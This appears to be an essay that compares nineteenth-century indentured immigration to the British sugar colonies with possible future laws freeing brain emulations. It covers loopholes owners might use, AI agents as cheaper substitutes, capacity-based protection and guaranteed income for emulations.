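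The navy landed more of them in Sierra Leone than anywhere else. Land was available there and the colony exported little, so officials soon stopped binding most adults. In the early 1840s they offered people in Sierra Leone a one-year indenture in the sugar colonies and a free passage home after five years. When bad reports came back and people stopped volunteering, officials began sending new arrivals without their consent, and withheld supplies from anyone who refused to leave.

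Over 30,000 Africans went to the sugar colonies in this way from 1842 to 1863. Officials often chose their destination before they left the slave ship. Once in the Caribbean, they could change employers, unlike indentured Indians, and several hundred eventually returned to Sierra Leone.

The 1833 Act freed people on the register of slaves but did not help people the navy rescued later. As late as 1860, new arrivals in the Bahamas had to serve fixed terms of labor.

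### How many came, and who paid

Published totals for Indian immigration differ, so the table gives ranges. The lower figures come from Country Studies, a series based on Library of Congress material. The last column follows Dippel and colleagues.

| Colony | Indian workers, 1838–1917 | Sugar's place in exports by 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| British Guiana | About 239,000 | Still dominant |
| Trinidad | 145,000–147,600 | Less than half |
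| Jamaica | 21,500–36,400 | Minor (25% by 1890) |
| St. Lucia | 1,550–4,350 | Less than half |
| Grenada | 2,570–3,200 | None |
| St. Vincent | 1,820–2,470 | None |
| St. Kitts and Nevis | About 650 | Still dominant |
| Barbados | Almost none | Still dominant |

British Guiana brought in more than two and a half Indian workers for each of its roughly 90,000 freed people. Jamaica, with over 300,000 freed people, brought in about one for every ten.

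Planters paid only part of the cost of bringing workers over. The colonies funded much of the early recruitment with taxes and loans, as Hui and Kambhampati explain. Trinidad used general revenue and an export tax, according to Laurence's *Opposition to indentured immigration in Trinidad (1845-1917)* (2004). Food and clothing were taxed at customs, so a freed worker who bought imported flour probably helped pay to bring in competitors.

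People in Trinidad objected to this from the start. In 1844 missionaries organized a protest that described the first immigration loan as legislation "enacted by planters against labourers". A year later Thomas Hinde, a schoolteacher and politician of mixed race, led a petition arguing that taxes would rise just as planters were trying to cut wages. By the 1870s cocoa growers, who hired free workers, were complaining that the export tax made them help pay for the sugar planters' unfree workers.

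Planters replied that immigration benefited the whole colony, and that the immigrants largely paid for themselves through duties on what they ate and wore. In 1897 a royal commission rejected the first argument as grounds for a subsidy, but advised keeping the subsidy until the sugar industry recovered.

### What immigration did to wages, strikes and sugar

Some supporters of immigration openly wanted to put pressure on freed people. *The Economist* argued that the islands needed a population at the "high pressure point" that would make Africans work hard.

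Immigration can explain only part of the first fall in wages, which was over by 1848. Indian recruitment for the West Indies had resumed only in 1845, and most of the fourteen colonies that Dippel and colleagues studied had not yet received any Indian workers by 1848.

The evidence from Trinidad in the 1890s is more suggestive. Officials found in 1895 that many indentured workers earned less than 84 cents a week, although the legal minimum was $1.25. Henry Alcazar, a barrister on the colony's Legislative Council, pointed out that laborers earned 35 to 40 cents a day in Port of Spain and on the railways, where no indentured workers competed with them, but only 25 cents on the estates. He blamed immigration for a 30 percent fall in wages since the 1860s, a claim Laurence considers somewhat exaggerated. Falling sugar prices could have caused some of the decline, and town wages may have been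 higher because living in town cost more.

Planters insisted that locally born workers would not weed, load cane or work a full week. Their critics answered that people would work more regularly for better pay. Laurence thinks this is impossible to prove, but finds good evidence that Trinidad had enough workers by 1903 at the latest. Planters still wanted more. Prudhomme David, a barrister, told a British inquiry in 1909 that this was because they valued the indenture, which let them send workers to jail, more than the labor.

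Norman Lamont, a planter who had stopped using indentured workers by 1901, agreed with David. But Lamont had since closed his sugar factory, and other planters took this as proof that sugar needed indenture. Lamont blamed other causes, including the £1,000 a year he paid in export taxes while his competitors got indentured workers. His case is weak evidence for either side because it involves only one estate.

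Immigration also made strikes harder to win. Freed workers in British Guiana struck successfully against worse terms in 1842. They struck again in 1848 after planters cut wages by about a quarter, but immigrants kept working on many estates and the strike failed. When Indian workers protested against low pay around 1870, laborers who were not under indenture did not join them.

Many people at the time believed that immigration had saved sugar in Trinidad and British Guiana, where production was expanding by the end of the 1850s. In Jamaica, by contrast, sugar fell from 77 percent of exports in 1850 to 25 percent in 1890. Domingues da Silva and colleagues claim that, before the twentieth century, nobody could grow sugar commercially in the Americas without slaves or workers under penal contracts. Barbados is a difficult case for them, since it kept growing sugar with almost no indentured immigrants.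 Its planters needed such workers less because freed people there had so little land.

The effect of immigration is hard to isolate because colonies chose how many workers to import. Jamaica lacked the capital for large schemes, according to King's College London's *Indian immigration*, and Pemberton's *Liberated into bondage* reports that officials thought Tobago could not afford immigration either. British Guiana and Trinidad had fertile land that attracted investment, so their sugar industries might have done better than Jamaica's even without immigration. Planters also wanted immigrants most where wages were high, which could hide any fall in wages that immigration caused. Dippel and colleagues think imported labor slowed sugar's decline in some colonies, but that soil, climate and hurricanes mattered more.

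### Workers whom a law for emulations could miss

An owner who had to free its emulations could look for similar workers whom the law did not cover. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Replacement | Rule that could leave it out | Why it would cost less | Could it suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made after the law's cut-off date | Freedom only for emulations already running | No wages, or no right to hosting | As much as a freed emulation |
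| Short-lived copy | Rights that begin after a period of service | No notice, savings or time to complain | As much as a freed emulation |
| Edited or partial emulation | A definition that requires a whole human mind | Less hardware, and perhaps no objections | Depends on what remains |
| Emulation run abroad | National borders | Weaker labor law | As much as a freed emulation |
| AI system | Legal personhood | No wages or rest, and possibly far less hardware | Unknown |

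A law that freed every emulation running on 1 January would not free a copy that the owner started from the same file on 2 January. The loophole would be less obvious in a law that freed all copies but gave hosting and hardware only to those running on the cut-off date. Employers would then prefer later copies, which would have to accept worse terms to keep running.

Human workers often have to work for months before they gain some of their rights. A copy that ran for one working day would never qualify, even if its employer had started a copy from the same file every morning for ten years. The law could prevent this by adding up the service of all the copies an employer runs from one file.

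An owner could edit an emulation and then claim that the result was no longer an emulation of anyone. For example, an emulated accountant without the parts that form lasting memories would need less hardware and might process invoices just as well. A commenter on Overcoming Bias expects engineers to copy useful parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one. Courts might therefore treat partial emulations as ordinary software for years before the first complete one asks for its freedom.

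Moving emulations abroad would be easy, because an owner could send a file across a border in minutes and sell the work over a network. Communication delays would limit this for some jobs. If a signal took a tenth of a second to reach a foreign server and return, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 100 seconds of its own time for each reply. It could still do long tasks that needed little communication, such as auditing a year of accounts.

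### AI systems as substitutes

AI systems are the only workers in the table that already exist. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, at its high-effort setting, scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

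An AI agent does not have to succeed every time to take work from an emulation. Suppose an employer tries the agent first and pays an emulation only if the agent fails. This saves money if

c < p × w

where c is the cost of running the agent and checking its work, p is its chance of success and w is the emulation's price for the job. For a $100 job, an agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time is worth trying if the attempt and the check together cost less than $40. If it succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time, the limit would be $2.50. This assumes that the employer notices every failure and loses nothing by the delay.

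AI will probably be much more capable by the time anyone emulates a human brain. Hanson's forecast that competition would push wages down to an emulation's running cost holds only if no cheaper worker can do the job. If an AI system could do it on a tenth of the hardware, the wage might fall to a tenth of the emulation's running cost. The emulation could not then support itself, however hard it worked, unless some customers paid extra for a human mind.

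Employers also have no legal duties to an AI system as a worker. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property. A court might read "artificial intelligence" in such a law to include emulations, since both are minds running on computers. Even if the law exempted emulations, an owner could edit one heavily and call the result an AI system.

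### Lost income and mistreatment

Indenture weakened freed people's bargaining position and let planters jail Indian workers for missing a day's labor. Many opponents of indenture in Trinidad blamed the immigrants. Newspapers attacked their religion, clothes and character, although the Indians suffered most from penal contracts. Freed emulations could make a similar mistake by demanding a ban on new copies instead of equal rights for them. Equal rights would remove much of employers' reason to prefer the new copies.

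An unprotected copy could take a freed emulation's income and also be mistreated. An AI system without experiences could cause only the loss of income, and some people would say that this wrongs nobody. On their view, an emulation has no more right to keep its job than a weaver had to keep out power looms. Customers would pay less, and no worker would have to do the boring jobs. Milner Gibson, a British politician who opposed slavery, similarly suggested that the sugar colonies spend their money on steam engines instead of importing laborers.

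But unlike a weaver who lost a job, an emulation that loses one must still rent a computer to stay alive. If a company creates an emulation to do a job and then replaces it with a cheaper system, the company has brought someone into existence who cannot survive without help. The company, or the government that allowed this, should make sure the emulation can keep running. This is a good argument for supporting the emulation, but not for requiring employers to keep giving it work.

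The other objection is that nobody knows which AI systems have experiences. Their owners would profit from assuming that none do, and a legislature that declared them nonsentient could be wrong. If some do have experiences, employers might mistreat millions of copies of the same system. This uncertainty is a reason to investigate and take cheap precautions, but not to treat every program as a person.

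### Protection by capacity, not origin

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, even if they came to exist in different ways. A law based on this principle would give later copies, short-lived copies and many edited copies the same protection as the emulations it first freed.

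Any test of capacity would give owners a reason to keep workers just below its threshold. If the law protected only minds that could make long-term plans, an owner could remove that ability and leave the capacity for pain. The law should therefore protect any worker with at least one of several capacities, and presume that anything made from a scan of a human brain qualifies until its owner proves otherwise.

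A comparable presumption would not work for AI systems, because they do not share a human brain's structure and their training can shape what they say about their feelings. A legislature could still protect some AI systems from cruelty without making them legal persons, as it does for animals. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would not necessarily prevent such protection.

### Equal costs and rules on imports

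British Guiana's law required planters to pay indentured workers the same rates as other laborers. Planters got around it by giving the two groups different tasks or putting them in different fields. An equal-pay rule for emulations would need to cover hosting, notice and rest as well as wages. Regulators would also have to check whether employers were inventing separate jobs for less protected copies.

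The law should also distinguish between savings from efficiency and savings from missing rights. Suppose a freed emulation costs $100 for some task, an unprotected copy on the same hardware costs $60, and an AI system without experiences costs $20. The copy is cheaper only because it has fewer rights, so the law should remove the $40 difference. An $80 tax on the AI system would protect the emulation's job, but everyone would pay $100 for work that could cost $20. A better rule would be not to subsidize AI with taxes on emulations, because such subsidies would make emulations pay for their own replacements, as freed people in Trinidad probably did.

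For work done abroad, the closest precedent is Britain's 1846 debate over sugar duties. Britain then charged a lower duty on sugar from its colonies than on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. William Gladstone, John's son, warned that equal duties would encourage slavery. Supporters of equal duties answered that British families should not have to pay more for sugar to help planters. Robert Peel added that Brazil might retaliate against British cloth, and Thomas Macaulay pointed out that British factories already depended on slave-grown cotton. Parliament phased out the difference in duties by 1854, and colonial planters used the extra competition to argue for more indentured workers.

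An import rule for emulated labor could face the same objections about prices and retaliation. It would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers could trace a barrel of sugar to a port, but an audit might look the same whoever had done it. The law could fine buyers who did not require foreign hosts to keep tamper-resistant logs and accept independent inspections. It should also forbid owners from sending an emulation's file abroad without the emulation's consent, to keep them from moving their workers before the law took effect.

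### Income that does not depend on work

If AI systems became cheaper than emulations at nearly everything, none of these rules would restore the emulations' wages. Emulations would need an income that didn't depend on being hired. Guaranteed hosting would keep them running, but they would also need money for data, companionship or anything else they wanted.

A payment fixed in dollars could lose value because AI systems and emulations would compete for the same hardware. If demand for AI doubled the price of computing, a $10 payment that had covered a year of hosting would cover only six months. The law could avoid this by guaranteeing a fixed amount of computing each year, plus cash. As with hosting, an emulation would share its payment with any copies it made of itself.

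Unemployed emulations would struggle to defend such a payment because they could not strike. Giving them shares in a fund that owned computers and AI companies would make it harder for a later government to take the income away, and would let them gain from the technology that had replaced them. The fund should be barred from investing in companies that run unprotected copies, because freed emulations would otherwise profit from keeping those copies unprotected.
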